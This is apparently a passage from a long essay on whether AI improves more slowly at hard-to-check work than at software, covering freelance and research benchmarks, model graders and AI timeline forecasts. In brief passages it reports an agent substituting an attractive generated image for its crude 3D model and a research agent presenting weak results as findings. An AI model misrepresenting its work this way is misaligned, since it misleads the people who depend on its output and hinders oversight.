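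Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's models had risen roughly in a straight line, which is compatible with an exponentially growing horizon. METR's curve is almost straight near a 50% success rate, so each doubling of the horizon adds about the same number of points, roughly 15 with a slope of 0.6.

Human experts graded these results, and each comparison took more than an hour. With three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, testing one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them almost as often, 66% of the time, but OpenAI does not treat it as a full replacement.

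Presentation could also sway the graders. Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because models have recognizable styles. For example, output from xAI's Grok sometimes included its name.

GDPval also gives some evidence that checking helps during the work, even when no program can grade the result. GPT-5 often lost because of obvious formatting faults, including black squares in more than half of its PDF files. When prompted to turn its files into images and inspect them, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt helped the model catch visible faults, but it would do less to correct a misunderstanding of what the client wanted.

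GDPval tasks leave little room for such misunderstandings. The request contains everything the model needs, and each task has only one round, so nobody asks questions or changes their mind. Models did worse when given less context. A model that beats experts at GDPval can therefore produce a good document from clear instructions, which is only part of most professional jobs.

### Complete freelance projects

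*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, presents a harder test. It uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. They took people an average of 28.9 hours each (median 11.5) and had a median price of $200.

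In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. *RLI* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, with three people voting on each result. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet every criterion and still be below professional standard.

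| Date | Best model | Projects completed to the required standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the ranking of 10 November. By that figure, the best agent went from completing 6 of the 240 projects to 99 in about a year. In February, Brand and Burnham had expected the Remote Labor Index to take longer to max out than GDPval or a third benchmark they reviewed.

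For a rough comparison with software, suppose a model passes 2.5% of a set of METR-style tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a year in which its time horizon doubled every four months would raise its success rate to about 13%, and doubling every 89 days would raise it to about 23%. In November, the second- and third-placed models on the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed about 21% of projects, and Fable 5.2 scored far above this range. Percentages from different tests don't share a scale, but if AI were improving much more slowly at this work than at software, we would expect scores below the range.

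Part of the rise came from giving agents more time, money and software. The first agents had one hour and at most $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. These changes can't explain the whole rise, since Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 reached only about 4% when the time limit was already considerably longer.

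One of the changes added a substitute for the tests that programmers have. Agents tended to overrate their own work, so a second agent now opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends them back until it approves them or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results. The second agent is no more reliable than any other model grader, but people still give the final grade.

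#### Why a model judge can exaggerate progress

The same group tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The group adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then used the judge to evaluate two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents | 3.3% | About 3% |
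| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but relying on it would have put the improvement from the earlier agents to Opus 4.8 at roughly sixfold, rather than the 2.5-fold that people found. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a picture of the model. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around the model to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D programs.

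This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's figures, which also come from a model judge. Newer models might score higher partly because their mistakes are harder to spot. Anthropic's judge grades text and code rather than 3D files, so it may miss fewer mistakes. The company's check on 127 strong human moves tests whether the judge favors models over people, but it doesn't test whether the judge increasingly overrates newer models.

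#### What the projects leave out

Agents' results on the Remote Labor Index don't follow the pattern that the claim about checking would predict. According to Scale AI, agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data, even though no test suite can check a logo. Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming projects often fail. Other AI systems may account for some of the agents' success, since the original setup let them call separate generators for images, speech and video. Agents struggle most when many files have to fit together, such as when different views must show the same house.

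The Center for AI Safety found that AI models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so it could not calculate a time horizon. The models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as writing down the notes of a recording, but they finished in minutes some digital artwork that would take a person hours. If this is typical of office and creative work, hours of human working time may be the wrong measure for forecasting AI progress in it.

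The projects are hard to check only in the sense that no program can grade them. A trained person can do so soon after opening the files. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that requires talking to the client. The rapid progress is therefore much stronger evidence about work that people can judge on sight than about work whose quality becomes apparent only months later.

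Agents also look weaker when they work inside an organization. In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the institute's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Some of the work may still have been useful, but the result is striking because Fable 5.2, one of the six, satisfied the evaluators on 41% of freelance projects.

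### Research that its authors rejected

AI research matters more to forecasts than logo design does, because many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will take over that research. Earlier studies showed that agents can do well when someone has turned a research goal into a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score.

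They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credits for running experiments, and internet access. The researchers, who knew the questions well, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

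The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. It then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

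The agent repeatedly sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. It mostly responded by adding caveats. It didn't fix the errors because that would have required a new research design, so a better grader alone would not have fixed these papers.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software probably didn't cause them. But two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agent had six days to answer, and nobody tested what a good researcher could do in six days. Above all, the study covers a single moment, so it shows a large gap in research performance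 but can't show whether that gap is closing.

At a 2025 workshop, one of three papers by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough in anonymous peer review to be accepted. Such results are weak evidence of faster progress, because a developer can submit many papers at little cost and mention only the successes. If ten papers each have a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

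The technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks as showing a flat 80% horizon. If he is right, this is the best sign of a rate gap in research, because METR found that 80% horizons on its own suite grew about as fast as 50% horizons. A model can still improve while its 80% horizon stays flat. If its 50% horizon doubles from four hours to eight while the slope of its success curve falls from 0.7 to 0.46, its 80% horizon stays at one hour. The model has become better at long tasks but no more dependable on short ones, which would still limit how much research a company could hand over unsupervised.

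### When the outcome comes late

Persuasion and forecasting look like counterexamples to the claim about checking. AI has matched strong human performers at both, even though it is hard to find out whether an argument has really changed someone's mind, and a forecast about next year takes a year to grade.

For forecasting, the past supplies an answer key. A developer can take a model whose training text ends in 2024, ask it about events in 2025, and have a program grade the answers at once. One common measure is the Brier score:

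B = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the model gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A single score is a noisy measure of forecasting skill, because events with a true probability of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. Averaging scores over thousands of old questions removes much of this noise.

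The answer key works only if the model hasn't seen it. A forecasting model that had read later news would seem far better than it was. GDPval has a small version of this problem, because about 5% of its tasks are written from an outdated point of view. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, and Brand and Burnham point out that a model with internet access can look up what happened.

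Researchers can measure persuasion in minutes by asking people what they think before and after a conversation with a model. They have to pay the participants, and the answers don't show whether the change will last. Still, a developer could collect thousands of these results in the time it takes to learn whether one research program was a good idea. Ordinary training on human preferences may also make models more persuasive, because it rewards answers that people approve of.

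So these two fields are better evidence against a crude version of the claim, that every slow outcome prevents progress, than against the claim itself. A slow outcome hinders progress less when a developer can use many past outcomes or find a quick substitute. Wei similarly argued that preparation can turn a task that is tedious to check into one with an answer key.

Old records are much less useful for choices that nobody made. The history of science shows what became of the projects researchers pursued, but not of those they turned down. This is also why Anthropic's judge had to guess where a model's suggested next step would have led. New businesses raise the same difficulty. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas,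 chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick could judge the plan straight away, but he would need a year of sales to find out whether it was a good business, and even then nobody would know how the other 21 ideas would have done.

A clear score doesn't guarantee progress either. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based game, 10 or 30 times in a row. They were given the rules, told to take notes, and told that only the last fifth of their games counted. An experienced person scored about 20 out of 21. The models scored far lower and barely improved from the first game to the last.

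The models played carelessly and explored too little. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost an average of 2.1 cards per round to the game's main form of damage, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. The choice of starting cards can double the highest possible score, yet the models tried few combinations. Epoch AI first found that a written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 points, although a later, more detailed guide helped more. The models also received a score only after a whole game, so they couldn't tell from it which of their many decisions had been wrong.

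These models' weights were fixed while they played, so the result doesn't count against automatic checks in training. Training a model on the game might well produce a strong player, which Epoch also considers plausible. The result shows that an agent can fail to learn on the job even with a reliable score and plenty of attempts. Similarly, the agents in ProgramBench failed to make good use of a program that could have given them the right answers.

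### Progress before anything passes

AI models can get better at research while their ideas still fall short of acceptable. People who use AI for research often find that every new model's ideas aren't good enough, so they may conclude that models aren't improving at this kind of work even if they are.

One researcher tested this by asking 12 models to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two AI players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a small neural network, which has to identify the digit from only six pixels. One player argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each plans its moves by searching through possible continuations. The models were released over three years and ranged from GPT-3's successor davinci-002 to GPT-5.6. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements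 each attempt met.

Almost no attempt fully succeeded before GPT-5. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models did, including all three by GPT-5.6. But the number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which could set up the digit classifier but failed at other parts. One of o1's attempts included a real search and a real debate. o3's programs looked mostly right but had subtle faults, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent.

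Steady improvement can look sudden when success requires meeting every requirement. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 98% | 75% |

Hardly anyone looking at the finished work would notice a large improvement from 50% to 80%, but a much smaller one, from 90% to 98%, turns an unreliable assistant into a fairly dependable one.

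The second lesson the researcher drew from the early failures was that a task can look impossible to check partly because models are still so bad at it. In 2023 this task would have seemed unsuitable for training with automatic rewards, because the attempts were so bad that a grader could hardly have told them apart, as when all eight attempts in a group score zero. Once models began to produce partly working programs, the same list of requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones.

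The test used a single task, one person's list of requirements, and three attempts per model, and all the models were from OpenAI. The original paper was also public, so newer models may have seen more discussion of it. The largest limitation is that the task was checkable, because it has a known right answer and someone who understood the experiment could list what a correct version needs. Nobody can write 14 such requirements for a good research question. The test shows that a long run of failures doesn't prove that progress has stopped, but it can't show that research judgement is improving without being noticed, or that it won't level off as Ord suggests.

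For work without a list of requirements, people can compare attempts with one another. From the start, evaluators on the Remote Labor Index compared two agents' work on the same project and chose the one closer to completing it. Scale AI reports that newer leading models consistently ranked above older ones while all of them were still failing more than 95% of projects. The success rate then began to climb. Researchers could apply the same method to open-ended research by giving the two NeurIPS questions to each new generation of agents and asking the original authors to rank the resulting papers. If newer papers kept ranking higher, the agents would be improving, even if the authors still rejected every paper.

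## What the gap does to timeline forecasts

People often forecast when AI will be able to do a month or a year of work by extending METR's software trend to those lengths. If AI is worse at hard-to-check work, it will reach those lengths later on such work. How much later depends on whether the gap is a level gap or a rate gap.

### When a month of work comes within reach

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on software, and this horizon doubles every four months. The wait until the horizon on some other kind of work reaches a given length is:

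M = D · log₂(g · H / h)

Here M is the wait in months, D is the doubling time in months, h is today's software horizon, H is the target length, and g is today's software horizon divided by today's horizon on the other work. Going from 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours is a 10.4-fold increase, which takes 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months.

| Horizon on hard-to-check work | Months until a work-month (167 hours) | Months until a work-year (2,000 hours) |
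|---|---|---|
| Same as for software | 13.5 | 27.9 |
| 3 times shorter, same growth rate | 19.9 | 34.2 |
| 20 times shorter, same growth rate | 30.8 | 45.2 |
| 3 times shorter, doubling every 8 months | 39.7 | 68.4 |

A level gap delays every target by the same amount, 6.3 months for a 3-fold gap and 17.3 months for a 20-fold gap. With the rate gap in the last row, the delay grows with the target, from 26 months for a work-month to 41 months for a work-year. Faster progress shortens the delay from a level gap. If horizons doubled every three months, a 3-fold gap would cause a delay of less than five months.

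The first row can't be right for all work. METR found computer-use horizons dozens of times shorter than software horizons, so even a 3-fold gap is too small for computer use. The 20-fold figure in the table comes from Greenblatt's gap between easily checked software and METR's tasks, and nobody has measured a gap of that size for hard-to-check work in general.

The last row looks unlikely for work that people can judge by looking at it. At half the software rate, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects, would have risen from 2.5% to roughly 6% in a year. It rose to 41%, partly because of larger budgets and better tools. For management and long-term research, nobody has published comparable scores over several years, so all three kinds of gap in the table remain possible.

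### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the closest thing to such a series for research. It estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other three come from fitting METR's success curve to those figures, assuming the shorter tasks take 2.8 hours and the longer ones take 5.7 hours.

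| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the success curve | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the software trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. This difference may be why people draw opposite conclusions from OpenAI's data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the 80% horizon to argue that real work is falling further behind forecasts every month.

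The 80% figures are fragile because they depend on extending the curve. OpenAI reports no success rate near 80% for either length of task. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, while the 50% horizon would rise only to 2.4 hours. The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October. The data are therefore some evidence against a large rate gap at 50% success, but they don't show whether there is one at 80%.

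Success also depended on the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Tasks in these groups may differ in length, but the order suggests that coding isn't always the easiest part.

Agents can be very useful even with success rates this low. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

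### Which parts of AI research are easy to check

Forecasts of very rapid progress depend on AI taking over AI research, and only some of that research is easy to check. In his April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt sorted an AI company's work by how easily an agent could check it.

| Research work | Easy to check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment | Yes | The agent can compare it with a slow version known to be correct |
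| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | The agent can test them as it builds them |
| Trying out prompts and agent software | Often | A good, cheap benchmark can score each version |
| Building training tasks with automatic graders | Unclear | It is hard to tell whether a task is sound, or how much harm flawed ones do |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | Mostly not | Confirming that a change works takes expensive runs |
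| Choosing, designing and interpreting experiments | No | These depend on judgement |

Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of today's AI research falls squarely in the easy group. If AI became excellent at that group alone, he would expect a moderate speed-up, after which other work would limit the company's progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of such a bottleneck in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their example, training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI reduced the computing power needed for one of them to zero, the total would fall by half, and no further improvement to that process would help.

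Checkable skill alone might be enough if it were extreme. Greenblatt imagines an AI that does easily checked work a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is otherwise no better than current models. He thinks it would greatly accelerate AI research, perhaps by finding large improvements through huge numbers of very small experiments. He offers this as a wild hypothetical, and we can't infer from it how much smaller an advantage would still be enough.

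#### A small gap in level and a larger one in judgement

Greenblatt estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap was not growing quickly. If horizons double every four months, a gap of that size would delay a forecast by only four to six months.

OpenAI's figures suggest a larger gap. The 51-minute horizon calculated for March is about 7 times shorter than the 5.7 hours reported for GPT-5.4 on METR's suite. The 2.2 hours calculated for October is about 18 times shorter than the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Both METR figures are second-hand and the rise between them is suspiciously fast, so the comparison can't show that the gap widened, but it does make a stable 2- to 3-fold gap look optimistic.

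Greenblatt worries more about judgement. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, agents completed pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The main obstacle was that they made poor choices or rated a result as good when it wasn't. He often made up for this by having them do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which meant a lot of low-value work.

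He thinks judgement is improving much more slowly than agents' general skills. One explanation he offers is that good judgement comes mostly from pre-training, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. He estimates that pre-training is improving perhaps 2 to 3 times more slowly than AI overall.

If horizons on judgement-heavy work grew at that pace, they would double every 8 to 12 months. With a 3-fold level gap as well, a horizon of one work-month would be 40 to 60 months away in the earlier example. Greenblatt's forecast ran to the end of 2028, 33 months after he refined it in March 2026. On these assumptions, full automation by then would require AI judgement to improve faster, or research to depend on judgement less than people think.

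#### Why he still raised his estimate

At the start of 2025 Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He cut this to about 15% later that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), partly because he doubted that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. In April 2026 he raised his estimate to just under 30%.

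The last figure covers two milestones. He gave about 26% to full automation, defined as the point where firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave 30% to "parity", where a company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He warned that his numbers changed a good deal whenever he reconsidered them.

Several of his reasons have little to do with the gap. New models had repeatedly beaten his expectations, and he expected a large increase in training compute in 2026. He also thought better software around the models would improve their performance.

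His other reasons depend on checkable work. Progress on easily checked software seemed to accelerate earlier than he had expected, and he took this as a sign that the same could happen elsewhere. He also thought much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research. People could supply the ideas and some of the judgement, while agents did months of work on their own, like very fast engineers with mediocre taste. This would speed up research well before AI had the judgement of a top scientist, which he thought was at least several years away at the current rate.

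The acceleration is the weakest of these reasons, since it rests on demonstrations. The argument about fast engineers is more convincing because it doesn't require the gap in judgement to close. But it supports a speed-up more directly than full automation, because somebody still has to supply the ideas.

### What task-by-task training says about the learner

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees the large investment in automatically graded training as a reason to expect slower progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he notes that an industry builds practice tasks to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't practice with every program they might need before they start work. He argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and that AI that can replace workers in general isn't close if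 they can't.

Patel illustrates this with a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel agrees, but thinks the reply misses why people are useful. The next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a training program for each would cost more than it saved, whereas a person can learn them from a few comments.

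One reply is that teaching a common tool once in training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for browsers and command lines, but says most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. Two findings fit his argument. Agents failed to meet Epoch AI's own standards for staff work, and models hardly improved at a card game they played up to 30 times.

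Companies' spending is weaker evidence about timelines than Patel suggests. A company that expected models to learn on the job within three years could still profit from selling Excel skills until then. The spending counts most strongly against the view that models that learn on the job are only months away.

Patel still expected AI to be able to do nearly all knowledge work within 10 or 20 years, and he thought human-level learning on the job would take perhaps 5 to 10. He wrote this before the progress of 2026, and he was among those who revisited their forecasts that November.

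### Data that exist only after deployment

Tom Reed (2026) makes a related argument about data in his forum post *The Goodhart Singularity*. He doubts that AI working only inside a data center could become superhuman at everything by automating AI research. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Reed begins by observing that models get good at what they practice. The internet contains programmers' actual work, because a program is text, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write convincingly about negotiating with investors without having seen a record of what the parties did at each step and how it turned out.

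People usually answer that future models will learn from less data. Reed replies that even a thousandfold gain in efficiency doesn't help where there is no relevant data at all. He thinks coding would have been hard to automate if the internet had never existed, and that most kinds of work are in that position.

He thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulated attempts are any good. Some facts also don't exist until somebody acts. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until a company offers it, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. Companies would therefore have to deploy AI throughout the economy and persuade customers to share the results, which takes time.

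Reed's argument is strongest for work such as starting a business or managing people, where the result depends on how others react. It is weaker for work that leaves a record, because developers can pay experts for examples and grading, as training-data companies already do. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved a small model's conversation without any conversational training. Since AI companies already sell agents to many businesses, his argument implies that progress on such work will depend on how quickly AI spreads and how much customers share, not that it will stop. That dependence could well produce a rate gap.

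He applies the same reasoning to learning on the job, arguing that automated researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a model can be scored clearly on how fast it learns a game it has never seen. But this raises the transfer question again, since a method that learns games quickly may or may not learn a new job quickly.

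### Could faster research close the gap?

People who expect rapid change answer both arguments by saying that AI only needs to speed up AI research enough for the missing methods to arrive sooner, which it could do before it can learn like a person. Patel finds this "super implausible", because systems without a child's ability to learn would have to discover how learning works. He also points out that companies teach models to make slides, a skill that isn't needed to automate AI research, which suggests that they expect models to go on generalizing badly.

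One reader replied to Patel that automated research would only have to speed up the usual process. If human-like learning were still 5 to 15 years away a few years from now, AI that writes all the code and helps analyze experiments could cut that to 1 to 3 years. The reader also suggested thinking of AI agents as a company, in which thousands of copies could notice a missing skill, build training tasks for it and retrain the model. The agents could then learn new jobs faster than people do, even if they needed a thousand times as much data. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

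The reader's figures imply that AI makes research about five times faster. Whether AI could reach that speedup depends on how strongly better models help developers build even better ones faster.

#### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which this loop would sustain its own acceleration, even with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is:

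r · e · c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They set r at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. Acceleration would then sustain itself if e were above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

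For comparison, they use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If the entire gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make the staff about nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average was probably further below the threshold. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise, and they believe the effect is getting stronger. Two of them called the calculation a very loose first draft in a note for METR (2026) and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

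They also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow kind. AI progress could therefore accelerate in mathematics, software and other easily checked work while remaining slower elsewhere. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in all areas. A forecast that is right about AI research could then be years too early about management. Progress might still spread, for example if a system optimizing benchmarks discovered how to learn from very few examples while in use.

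*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Even this forecast therefore depends on some progress outside software.

Greenblatt thought that if AI reached parity in AI research before 2035, it would take about 1.75 more years to beat top human experts at essentially all remote work. His median dates for the two milestones were about 3.5 years apart. They were further apart because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up and push the later median back. The gap between median dates therefore overstates how long a forecaster expects to wait between the milestones.

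#### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. It used an internal index similar to the ECI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

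METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. At that speed, 5 to 15 years of research would take about 3 to 9 years, a much smaller compression than the reader's fivefold one.

Such a speed-up is also compatible with a loop below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, because a better tool can raise the pace of research without making it keep rising by itself. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing, although METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration.

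The index has the same limitation as METR's original suite, since most of its tests have clear goals and checkable results. The finding is good evidence that progress on checkable work has accelerated, at least if METR's preferred assumptions are right, but it doesn't show whether progress on judgement has accelerated too. If it hasn't, the gap is now growing faster than before.

### How the AI Futures forecasts handle the gap

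The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The group's original model extended METR's trend to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters could allow for the difference between benchmarks and real engineering by requiring a very long horizon on the benchmark.

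The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, this threefold cut brings the date forward by 6.3 months, the same as removing a threefold level gap. Partly as a result, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helps lead the project, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

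By August the AI Futures Project considered this method too weak to rely on alone. It explained that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It instead gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Using coding uplift avoids much of the gap because it concerns real work rather than test tasks. In the simplest version of this forecast, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate.

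Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But nobody has measured uplift well. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method made the figure too low. Anthropic's staff reported about 4. If the current uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, the wait would be 33 months. The new method avoids the uncertainty about the gap, but it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, which are also uncertain.

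The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs for each method themselves and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views.

They disagreed about how much hard-to-check work should matter. Eli Lifland thought a shortage of data would probably delay the dates a little, especially if AI-generated data proved unreliable. Brendan Halstead pointed to early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. These results count against Greenblatt's view that judgement is lagging, but P-Zero used tasks whose answers it could verify. A model could be good at predicting which of several quick experiments will work and still be poor at choosing a research program.

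METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company with such AI would rather rely on it entirely for research than employ the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but cautioned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

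This revision relies heavily on an index of mostly checkable tests to predict a milestone that also requires judgement. The revision could still be right if research needs less judgement than Greenblatt thinks, or if faster progress on checkable work soon improves judgement too. But the index can't establish either, and someone who doubted both in August would have little reason to change their mind.

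Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate pointed to faster progress than Greenblatt had expected. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't see how METR assessed the expensive experiments and research judgement that Greenblatt expected to hold AI back.
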